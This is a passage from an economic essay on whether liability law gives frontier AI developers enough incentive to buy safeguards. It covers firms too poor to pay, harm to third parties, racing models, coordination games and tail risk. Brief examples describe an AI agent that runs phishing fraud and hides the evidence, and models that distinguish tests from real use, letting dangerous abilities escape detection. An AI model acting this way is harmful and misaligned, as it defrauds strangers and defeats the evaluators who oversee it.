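Suppose a start-up has $13 million and an 80% chance of causing $14 million of harm. A $3 million precaution would cut the chance to 60%. That would prevent $2.8 million of expected harm, slightly less than the precaution costs, so a rich company would decline it. The start-up would buy it. Without the precaution, it expects to lose 80% of its $13 million, or $10.4 million. With the precaution, it spends $3 million and expects to lose 60% of the remaining $10 million, for a total of $9 million. The precaution's expected cost to the start-up is only $1.2 million, because there is still a 60% chance of harm, in which case the $3 million would have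 gone to victims anyway.

Miceli and Segerson explain that a dollar of care costs such a company only *1 − p* dollars, where *p* is the chance of an accident. This discount is negligible for catastrophes. In the trillion-dollar example, the chance is never above 1%, so a dollar of safeguards costs the developer at least 99 cents. Allowing for the discount lowers the strict-liability threshold from $500 billion to $499.5 billion. Trout adds that the discount applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely, not to those that make it less severe.

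### Leaving the risk with a smaller company

A rich company that does hazardous work itself risks all its assets, but it can reduce what it has at stake by leaving the work to a small firm, which may be the only one victims can collect from. In a 1990 study of large-scale, long-term hazards, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that hazardous work had moved to small firms. Miceli and Segerson cite it to support the point that firms may arrange their corporate structures to shield their assets. Trout regards it, together with Judson Boomhower's later study of oil and gas drilling, as strong evidence that companies respond to limits on what they can be made to pay. The move to small firms is indirect evidence, though, because firms can also specialise in hazardous work for cost reasons unrelated to liability.

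In *The Judgement Proof Opportunity*, van't Veld (1997) treats a firm's financial decisions as part of its response to liability. For instance, a company that borrows against its data centres gives lenders a claim on them ahead of any accident victims.

A developer could hand some hazardous testing to a tiny contractor, though frontier training is too expensive for that. Risky work can also move to poorer companies without anyone arranging it. If a rich developer holds back a product because it has a lot to lose, a start-up with very little to lose can release something similar. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes holding AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damages, so competitors would share liability for those caused by such a start-up.

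### Could today's developers pay?

In 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, which he judged to be about the most commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have little trouble, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but that start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt. Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money, depending on how investors reacted.

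Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's most important distortion. He thought the race for market share and founders' overconfidence were probably at least as serious. He doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

He may be right, but that does not show that inability to pay is a minor problem. A developer with $80 billion at stake in the trillion-dollar example buys no more safeguards than one with $20 billion, because both have too little to lose. At the value the US government places on a life, $20 billion corresponds to only about 1,400 deaths. Trout's test suits his question of how much insurance could improve matters, but it is too small to show whether a developer could pay for a catastrophe.

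Even by Trout's own test, the answer has changed for the two largest start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which could probably now find $20 billion. When Trout wrote, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and had about $2 billion in yearly revenue. In mid-2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to TechFinitive's *Anthropic’s IPO is a milestone for AI*, and its revenue, like OpenAI's, is now tens of billions of dollars a year.

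Neither could easily pay $142 billion, the value of the 10,000 deaths in the earlier example. Anthropic's $65 billion would cover less than half of it, even if the company had not yet spent any. Anthropic could not quickly pay it out of income either. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 exceeded its compute bill by about $7.4 billion, before salaries and other costs. Even if all of that went to victims, paying $142 billion at the same rate would take more than nine years. Revenue is growing fast, but so is spending on compute, and customers might leave a company that had caused 10,000 deaths. Courts might award less than $142 billion, which would be easier to pay, but only because the company would be charged less than the value of the harm.

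If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers with unpaid contracts could compete with victims for whatever money was left. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity through 2029, according to the website The State of AI. The payments from October 2026 onward would total nearly $50 billion.

The largest technology companies could perhaps pay $142 billion, though none has net assets close to $1 trillion. But a parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so victims might be unable to claim Alphabet's assets if the legally responsible company were a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind. Trout thought xAI might be better able to pay because Musk backed it, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names SpaceX as its owner, but neither Musk nor SpaceX would have to pay merely because they could afford to.

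### Why market value is not money for victims

A company valued at $965 billion does not have that much money to pay victims. The valuation is the price of its newly sold shares multiplied by the total number of shares, and investors paid only $65 billion for the new ones. Most of the rest is an estimate of future profits, which a catastrophe would sharply reduce just when victims needed the money.

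After an accident, the company could sell more shares as long as its business was worth more than it owed. If it owed $142 billion and its business was worth only $100 billion, new investors' money would go to the victims, so nobody would invest. The victims might then take over the company through bankruptcy and collect its future profits. How much they received would depend on how much of the business survived.

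An AI start-up may not hold its value well in bankruptcy. Trout points out that much of that value lies in algorithms, brand and the knowledge of its staff, which are harder to sell than factories. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so the staff could leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, hundreds of employees threatened to go to Microsoft.

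### What the owners would lose

The prospect of losing value when a company fails can deter its owners, even if that value never reaches the victims. According to Trout, the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric included this loss in a 2017 model, where an owner whose company goes bankrupt loses its future profits as well as its current assets.

Suppose the developer with $200 billion also expects future profits worth $500 billion, all of which would disappear after the trillion-dollar accident. Its owners then have $700 billion to lose. This is above the $500 billion threshold for strict liability, so they buy full safeguards, even though victims would still receive only $200 billion. The owners may even be too careful, because an accident that did only $250 billion of harm would also ruin the company and cost them $700 billion.

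Companies can also fail because they earn too little, and spending on safety can make that more likely. With $700 billion at stake, full safeguards save the owners $2.1 billion a year in expected losses and cost an extra $1.5 billion, leaving a margin of $0.6 billion. But if full safeguards also slow the product down and let competitors take the market, they could raise the yearly chance of losing the $500 billion. An increase of more than 0.12 percentage points would eliminate the margin, and the owners would return to basic safeguards.

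Evans and Gilpatric found that companies can take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat to their survival. When poor profits are the main threat, companies take even less care than Shavell's model predicts. Trout thinks AI start-ups are in the second situation, because they spend their investors' money quickly and fear falling behind more than a rare accident. He cites research linking financial strain to less safe products and more workplace injuries, though he notes that a simple shortage of money could also explain those results.

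OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to fear running out of money than they did in 2025, so the prospect of losing the company should now push them harder towards safety. A small lab that needs a successful release to survive may still be pushed the other way. Evans and Gilpatric warned that the effect of a company's finances on its incentive to invest in safety is less predictable when it launches a major new product that could succeed or fail badly, as frontier developers often do.

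Many shareholders also have less at stake than these figures suggest. Axios expects most institutional investors to spread their money across the large AI companies. Such investors would recover part of their loss if a ruined developer's customers moved to its competitors.

### The prospect of a rescue

Owners also have less to fear if they expect the government to save their company. This is a form of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. A government may promise never to rescue a careless developer, but the promise is hard to believe if the company's failure would further damage the economy. Such expectations contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

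Trout identifies two conditions for the problem to arise in AI. An accident must be large enough to need an emergency response, and the government must see the industry as too important to the economy or national security to let it fail. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn about. He thinks the second is becoming more likely, because administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical.

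The effect of a government rescue on the owners' incentive to invest in safety depends on its form. In the example, the owners would have $500 billion of future profits to protect after victims had taken the company's $200 billion. If they expected more than a 40% chance that the government would preserve those profits, they would go back to basic safeguards. A rescue that kept the models running but left the old shareholders with nothing would not weaken their incentive. Relief payments to victims would weaken it only if they replaced damages the developer could have paid.

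Less visible help for companies can also shift costs to the public. Trout mentions emergency services that contain the damage, cheap loans, and government contracts that help a company recover. His brief look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill suggested that such help was quite limited, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. The spill is an imperfect guide because BP, the main company involved, was rich enough to pay. The government would face a harder choice if the company responsible could not pay the victims.

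A catastrophe could also turn the government against the industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a public and regulatory backlash damaged American nuclear companies' profits and slowed their expansion. Trout observes that the more likely such a backlash is, the less likely a rescue. Anthropic in particular would be unwise to count on federal help after its dispute with the Trump administration. A government also has less reason to save a developer whose customers can switch to a competitor. It would have much more reason if banks, hospitals and the armed forces all depended on one company's models and could not replace them quickly.

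## Costs and benefits that fall on others

Even a developer that could pay any judgment might spend too little on safety. The argument that liability is enough also assumes that the developer is liable for all the harm it causes, keeps the benefit of its precautions, and loses no more from delay than society does. All three assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

### Strangers have no business to withdraw

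Suppose an AI agent working for someone else steals a woman's identity, and she loses $5,000. If she isn't a customer of the agent's developer, she has no subscription to cancel. If she pays $20 a month for one of its products, cancelling would cost the company $240 a year, but she would have to give up a product that never harmed her. Weil describes this as a classic market failure, in which developers and users keep the revenue and savings from AI while strangers bear many of the costs.

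The buyer of an AI system may not notice the harm it does. Askell and colleagues mention software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. A biased score mostly hurts the accused, who did not choose the software and cannot switch to another.

In theory, outsiders could pay a developer to take more care, as customers do through higher prices. But a catastrophe that harms third parties might threaten hundreds of millions of people, and each of them would be better off letting the others pay.

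### Harm that the courts miss

Outsiders therefore depend on the law, which misses several kinds of loss.

Some harm is so diffuse that it is hard to hold any one company liable for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of declining trust in online sources. If AI-written reviews misled 50 million people into wasting $10 each, the damage would be $500 million, but nobody would sue over $10. Class actions can combine small claims, but only when the victims know who harmed them.

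Other harm comes years later. Suppose a developer expects to pay $1 billion in damages in 20 years and wants a 10% yearly return. It would spend at most $149 million today to avoid that payment, whereas a government that discounted the future at 3% a year would spend up to $554 million. Askell and colleagues point out that future generations, who may bear some of the harm, cannot penalize a company today.

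Harm can also be impossible to trace. Suppose criminals would defraud 100,000 people a year without AI, and 140,000 once a particular model is available. The model would be responsible for 40,000 of the frauds, but each victim could show only a 29% chance that theirs was one of them. Courts usually require a better-than-even chance, so all 140,000 would lose in court.

Victims of purely financial losses often get no compensation, even when the cause is clear, and Hugging Face may be one of them. If a criminal deliberately used the model to cause the loss, the victim can sue the criminal, who may be abroad, unknown or penniless. The developer is a better target, but it may convince the court that it could not have foreseen the crime.

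Sometimes nobody is legally at fault. In Weil's example, an AI agent sends phishing emails to build a profitable business and hides the evidence, so a careful user would neither prevent nor detect the fraud. To show that the developer was at fault, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it omitted and that would have protected them, and there may not be one. Weil expects courts to ask only whether a developer used well-established safety techniques.

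These gaps can change which safeguards a developer buys. In the trillion-dollar example, victims could collect at most $200 billion, and basic safeguards saved the developer $1 billion a year in expected damages for $0.5 billion. If there is only a 40% chance that a court will hold the developer liable after an accident, the saving falls to $0.4 billion and it buys no safeguards. A developer able to pay the whole $1 trillion would still buy basic safeguards, but it would no longer buy full ones, because they would cost another $1.5 billion and save it only another $1.2 billion.

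The 40% figure is invented. A trillion-dollar harm would certainly lead to lawsuits, but if a terrorist used a model to help start a pandemic, the victims might struggle to prove where the pathogen came from, let alone which model the terrorist had used.

### Share prices after pollution and after fraud

A company's reputation might make up for gaps in the law if customers and investors punished it for harming strangers. Economists have tested this by measuring how far a company's shares fall when news of its misconduct breaks. If the fall exceeds the legal costs, the difference suggests that investors expect customers, suppliers or lenders to stop dealing with the company or demand better terms.

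Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost significant market value after breaking environmental laws, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, and the first press report of an allegation cut a company's share value by an average of 1.69% over two days. When the researchers excluded cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss in share value, an amount they could not statistically distinguish from zero. Share prices fell further when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the type of harm made no difference.

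By contrast, Mirova notes that in the team's earlier work on fraud, lost reputation made up over 90% of the penalty companies bore. The victims of those frauds traded with the company. Cheated investors can demand a higher return and cheated customers can buy elsewhere, but the neighbors of a leaking factory usually can't penalize it in these ways because they don't trade with it.

The sample ended before social media and sustainable investing became common, so reputation might matter more now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share prices fell by less than in the earlier study. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value.

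These studies imply that, for AI developers, reputation is a poor substitute for the law when the victims are outsiders. Investors mark down the shares mainly because they expect the company to face legal penalties, so the shares fall much less when such penalties are unlikely.

There are two reasons not to apply this directly to a frontier developer. First, customers learn little about paint from a leak at the factory, but an AI agent that attacks a stranger's computers may be the same one that the developer's customers use on their own, so they could leave out of concern for themselves. Second, the violations were far smaller than a catastrophe. Where Karpoff and colleagues had data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average cleanup or compliance bill was $93.6 million.

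A catastrophe could cost a developer much more business. In the example with a 40% chance of liability, basic safeguards would become worth buying if the accident cost the developer more than $20 billion in lost business on top of any damages. An accident that did a trillion dollars of harm might well cause a loss that large. Full safeguards would become worth buying only if the lost business exceeded $420 billion.

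### Safety research that helps competitors

A developer that discovers a way to make AI safer usually captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a research project costs $100 million and would spare each of five developers $40 million of expected losses. Together, the five would gain $100 million after paying for the project, but a developer that did the work alone and could not charge the others would lose $60 million.

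Trout argues that AI safety research is especially prone to this problem. Algorithms are easier to copy than factories, and most of the cost comes before the developer knows whether the idea works. A fixed research cost is also harder to recover when competition leaves each company with a smaller share of the market.

The problem is milder for improvements to established techniques such as training on human feedback, which also make a developer's own products better. Trout is more worried about exploratory work, such as finding safe ways to use AI systems that nobody can trust, or understanding what happens inside a neural network. This work may need scientific breakthroughs to succeed, and competitors could then use them.

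Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said that safety research should have more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and he takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The survey supports his argument only weakly, because respondents did not have to compare the benefit of extra research with its cost.

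Developers give away some valuable research. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of Anthropic's cheaper classifiers, and competitors could use the same approach. Publishing may help a company recruit researchers or influence industry standards. A company may also benefit from making its competitors safer, because their accidents can hurt it.

### One accident and a whole industry

The backlash after Three Mile Island hurt the whole American nuclear industry, not just the plant's owner. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout explains that buyers often know an industry's reputation better than the safety of any one company's product, so careless firms can benefit from the reputation of careful ones.

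Suppose a major AI accident would cost five developers $100 billion in lost business, split equally among them. A precaution that costs one of them $150 million and cuts the chance of the accident by half a percentage point would save the industry $500 million on average. That developer's share of the saving is only $100 million, so it doesn't buy the precaution.

The result changes if customers blame the company rather than the technology. After an accident, the careless developer might lose $60 billion of business, $40 billion of it to competitors. The developer would then lose more than the industry as a whole, which would lose $20 billion, and so would have a stronger incentive to take care. Customers can probably single out one company more easily after a small accident than after a catastrophe that makes governments distrust every frontier model.

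Shared reputation also gives companies a reason to conceal problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactors, the lawsuit began to expose damaging information about both. According to Trout, other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did. The industry also set up a system in which operators monitored one another.

Companies that care about everyone's welfare can still cause an accident by misjudging a risk. Philosophers call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it.

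### Profit lost to a competitor

Competition distorts developers' decisions about how long to delay a release for safety work. Suppose basic safeguards delay the release of the model in the trillion-dollar example, and customers who would have brought in $0.6 billion of profit a year go to a competitor with a similar product. The safeguards now cost the developer a total of $1.1 billion a year but save it at most $1 billion in damages, so it doesn't buy any, even if a court is certain to hold it liable.

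The $0.6 billion in profit that the developer loses is largely a transfer rather than a cost to society, because the competitor earns it and the customers still have a model. The safeguards therefore still cost society close to $0.5 billion, and they prevent $5 billion of expected harm.

Delay does harm society if the competitor's model is worse or if nobody else offers the same service. Users can then lose much more than the developer loses in profit. If a company held back a valuable tool for medical research, for instance, it would lose only its fees, but progress that patients need might be set back by years. Premise three can therefore fail in either direction, because the developer's loss from delay may be larger or smaller than society's. The fear of losing customers to a competitor, however, always pushes developers to release sooner.

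Askell and colleagues describe how a developer that cuts safety work to move faster worsens its competitors' prospects, which gives them a reason to cut safety work too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth the risk. They suggest that regulation, liability and the market keep drug companies out of such a race by already making them pay for more of the harm they cause. The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they note that a leader far ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

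### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

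A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at *1 − e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a safe rival as bad as a disaster. When *e* is close to 0, it hardly cares who wins as long as the AI is safe.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, and let the leader's advantage be *Δ*. If the second team accepts defeat, the result is worth *(1 − e)s* to it, where *s* is the leader's level of safety. To win, it would have to choose a level of safety just below *s − Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s − Δ*. It accepts defeat only if

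*(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ*, or *s ≤ Δ/e*.

The leader therefore cannot choose a safety level above *Δ/e*, its advantage divided by the enmity, without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 60%. With an advantage of 0.05 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is only 5%.

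More teams can mean less safety. If each of *n* teams knows only its own skill, and all skill levels between zero and some maximum are equally likely, a team with skill *c* chooses a safety level of *s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e)*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 1, a team whose skill is 1 chooses 50% safety against one competitor and 20% against four.

*Racing to the precipice* concludes that the risk also rises as teams learn more about one another's abilities and their own. A team that discovers it is far ahead can take more care, but one that discovers a close competitor may cut its safety work sharply.

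Newer work suggests that secrecy can be dangerous too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The difference from Armstrong and colleagues' result makes sense, because a company in a single race has reason to hurry when it sees a close competitor, while companies that want to slow down together need to know that the others have done so.

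All these models simplify a great deal. The race that Armstrong and colleagues model has one winner and a definite end, with no customers or courts. Real AI companies may compete indefinitely to stay ahead, and several can make money at once.

There is some evidence that people respond to such pressure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. Unsafe development always pays more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raises the company's chance of losing everything it has earned. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a race of this kind chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and also responded to what their opponent had just done. Participants have far less to lose than a company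 does, so the size of the effect may be different for real companies.

### When competitors would hold back together

Askell and colleagues ask when a developer would take care if its competitors might not. The developer's profits below, in billions of dollars, are invented and allow for the risk of accidents.

| | Competitor takes care | Competitor cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes care | 10 | 0 |
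| Developer cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

If the developer thinks its competitor will take care with probability *p*, it expects $10*p* billion from taking care and $(8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)) billion from cutting corners. It takes care only if *p* is more than two thirds. Both companies would get $10 billion if they both took care and $4 billion if they both cut corners, but they may still both cut corners because each doubts that the other will take care.

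Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust.** Each company is more confident that the other will take care, which raises *p*.
- **Shared upside.** Mutual care is worth more than 10.
- **Low exposure.** A company loses less by being the only careful one. If it earned 2 instead of 0, the necessary level of trust would fall to one half.
- **Low advantage.** A company gains less by cutting corners while the other takes care. If it earned 12 instead of 8, no amount of trust would be enough.
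- **Shared downside.** Mutual carelessness is worse for both. If it earned them 1 each instead of 4, a trust level of one third would be enough.

Liability, regulation and customer pressure can all make carelessness less profitable. Cooperation is also easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each can punish a competitor that breaks an agreement. This threat is weak if one breakthrough could give a company a decisive lead, since its competitors might have no later chance to punish it.

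### Competition that raises safety

Competition may lead companies to improve safety rather than cut it when customers can easily switch between similar products and can see how safe each one is. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that such competition can even lead to more precaution than is efficient. Tsoy's result for competing businesses that use an AI model is similar.

These results mostly concern accidents that harm customers. In the simplest economic models, competition does not reduce care to prevent accidents that harm third parties, as long as liability works. Trout concludes that competition can reduce care when safety research has large fixed costs and helps competitors, or when other investments pay better. The data are inconclusive. In a 1986 study, Farber and Martin found more investment in pollution control in industries dominated by a few firms, but later research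 contradicted this finding.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 some of the companies in the race asked for help in slowing it. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first of these steps. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

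One would expect this from companies that want to take more care but fear losing business if they do so alone. Their leaders' statements are therefore some evidence that a developer loses more by delaying when its competitors keep going, which contradicts premise three. The statements are also hard to reconcile with Altman's claim in the same month that AI companies would pace the technology safely on their own.

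But a company with no interest in safety could also welcome an agreed slowdown. Halving Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use would save the company about $6 billion a year, on the Tom's Hardware estimate. If every major developer did the same, none would have to fear falling behind, and much of the burden would fall on customers, who would wait longer for better models. Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements that benefit companies by harming their customers, so a joint slowdown would need a convincing justification on safety grounds.

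ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to delay a model. Meta's delay and OpenAI's pauses show that developers sometimes hold back on their own despite competition, but not whether the delays were as long as society would have wanted.

The companies' promises are better evidence than their requests of how much profit they would give up for safety. Even so, Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments reveal little, because giving evaluators access costs far less than slowing down. At the end of the month, six companies, including these two, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Its reported terms did not include a slower pace. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to reach if they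 were free to tell competitors whether a developer had slowed down.

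## Harm that cannot be priced

Outside evaluators might be able to confirm that a developer has slowed down, but they cannot tell it how likely its next model is to cause a catastrophe. The argument that liability is enough depends on the developer being able to estimate that chance and the size of the harm. It usually can for common accidents, at least roughly. For the worst accidents, the argument can fail in three ways: nobody may know the probability, the average loss may depend mostly on rare extremes, and the accident may leave no court, claimant or company behind.

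### A probability nobody knows

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* classes the dangers of AI as uncertainty, because they are new and poorly understood, and there is little evidence about them. That is one reason insurers have been reluctant to cover them.

Researchers can estimate the chance of some rare catastrophes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, gives the example of a large asteroid hitting the Earth. Astronomers can estimate the chance within fairly narrow limits because they know something about asteroid orbits and how often collisions happened in the past. Without such a record, researchers can learn about the middle of the range of outcomes from experience, but the extremes are too rare to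 appear in their data.

Expert opinion does not settle how large the risk from AI is either. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. An estimate that varies this much is little help to a developer deciding whether to buy a particular safeguard. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

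A developer still has to decide whether to adopt safeguards when their benefit is uncertain. If full safeguards in the trillion-dollar example might cut the yearly chance of the harm by anywhere from 0.03 to 3 percentage points, they would prevent between $0.3 billion and $30 billion of expected harm a year. A company under pressure to release can choose an estimate near the bottom of that range, and probably nothing will happen to prove it wrong. A cautious company can just as easily choose an estimate that is too high.

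### An average that depends on where one stops counting

Knowing the chance of a large accident would not be enough if some large accidents are far worse than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a harm above $1 billion is 1%, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the size of the harm. The chance is then 0.1% for harms above $10 billion and 0.01% for harms above $100 billion. In general, the yearly chance of a harm above *x* is 0.01 × ($1 billion/*x*).

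Harms between $1 billion and $10 billion add about $23 million a year ($10 million × ln 10) to expected harm. Harms between $10 billion and $100 billion are ten times as large but a tenth as likely, so they add another $23 million, as does every further tenfold step. The formula has no cutoff, so the total depends on where the analyst stops counting. It is $69 million a year for harms up to $1 trillion and $138 million for harms up to $1 quadrillion.

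The result changes a great deal if the chance falls a little faster or more slowly.

| Size of harm | Added expected harm if the chance falls as 1/√*x* | As 1/*x* | As 1/*x*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | $22 million | $23 million | $18 million |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | $68 million | $23 million | $1.8 million |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | $216 million | $23 million | $0.18 million |
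| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $684 million | $23 million | $0.02 million |

All three curves give the same chance of a billion-dollar harm, but a harm above $10 billion happens about once in 300, 1,000 or 10,000 years, depending on the curve. No developer will ever have records long enough to distinguish between the curves.

This matters much less to the developer than to everyone else. A developer with $20 billion in assets that victims can claim has expected damages of between $20 million and $79 million a year, depending on the curve. Society's expected annual harm, counting harms of up to $10 trillion, is between $20 million and $990 million. The developer can estimate its own losses tolerably well because it can't lose more than its assets, so its estimate leaves out the harm that nobody can calculate.

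### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that cost-benefit analysis can fail completely when the worst possible outcomes are bad enough. He was writing about climate change, and his argument has three steps.

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. On a standard assumption about risk aversion, someone reduced to a tenth of today's consumption values it 100 times as much.
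2. Researchers have to estimate how widely future outcomes are spread from a limited number of observations. The true spread may be much larger than their estimate, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely.
3. As one considers worse and worse disasters, their probability then shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows. The average of that value is therefore infinite.

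Let *C* be future consumption as a share of today's and *η* the degree of risk aversion. An extra unit of future consumption is worth *C^(−η)*. If *C* falls to *e^(−y)*, the extra unit is worth *e^(ηy)*. This value grows exponentially with *y*, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of *y*.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, derived from the value that society places on its own survival. That value, *λ*, is measured in years of consumption per person. When *η* is 2, the minimum is *1/(1 + λ)* of today's consumption. An ordinary value of a statistical life gives a *λ* of about 100 and a minimum of about 1%. A *λ* of 1,000 gives about 0.1%.

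The dismal theorem states that the amount society would give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as *λ* does, for any finite amount of data. The practical difficulty is that *λ* should represent something like the value of civilization, which nobody knows. Weitzman wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, but he thought analysts were wrong to leave out extreme outcomes just because their probabilities were small and imprecise.

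He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes of comparable scale. He considered climate change far more critical than any of them, though he admitted this was perhaps little more than intuition.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he illustrated the issue with a rule about how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Planning for a once-a-century earthquake might require a distance of 100 metres. If planning for rarer earthquakes barely changes the distance, planners can safely ignore the extremes. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no best rule. Only this last case, which he calls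 strong tail dominance, corresponds to the dismal theorem.

One of Nordhaus's two main objections is that the theorem treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that had only a one in 10²⁰ chance of arriving. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

His other objection is that extreme outcomes may be too rare to make the average infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, he assumes that the chance of consumption falling to a fraction *c* of its normal level is proportional to *c^k*. The average is then infinite only if risk aversion is at least *k* + 1. He estimated *k* from falls in output, many caused by wars or commodity prices, in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of his estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If *k* is 3, risk aversion would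 have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. For climate change, he also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue for an upper limit on how much the planet could warm when carbon dioxide doubles.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered the original version of these criticisms. He said he was more committed to the basic idea than to the mathematics. He also pointed out that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of utility function, so if it gave absurd results at the extremes, those models depended on fragile assumptions too.

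I think Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, and Weitzman is right that removing it leaves a finite answer that depends on where one sets the limit. Nordhaus's evidence is less reassuring for AI. AI has no equivalent of the ice cores to show how bad an accident could get, and a history of national economic disasters contains no case of every country collapsing at once.

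Nordhaus points out that if no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, they make no difference to which policy is best. This point does carry over well, since Hand's test also counts only the harm that the next precaution would prevent. The estimated benefit of a filter that stops novices from getting help with a biological weapon should not include the value of preventing a model's escape, however large that value is.

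### Nobody left to sue

Liability would fail for some harms even if everyone agreed on their probability and price. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls these harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction, disasters that leave the courts unable to function, and damages too large for any company or insurer to pay. The limits on a developer's assets explain only the last group. In the first two, no victim could collect even if the developer had unlimited assets. Weil proposes charging developers earlier, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

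Suppose the harm in the trillion-dollar example were the collapse of the legal system. The developer's expected damages would be zero with or without safeguards, so it would buy neither basic nor full safeguards unless it had some other reason to.

### Why the value of a life does not scale up

Pricing extinction by multiplying the value of one life by the world's population is misleading in two ways. At the US government's $14.2 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to about $114 quadrillion.

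The value of a statistical life applies only to small risks, because multiplying it by a large risk gives more than people could pay. Few people could pay $14.2 million to escape certain death. Using a value of $10 million, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the annual output per person of about $85,000.

It also leaves out much of what extinction would destroy. Someone who buys a safer car assumes that their children, their country and their work will still be there if they die. Extinction would remove all of these, as well as everyone who would have lived later. Weitzman therefore thought that the ordinary value of a life might be much too small for this purpose, and there is no reason to expect this error to cancel the first.

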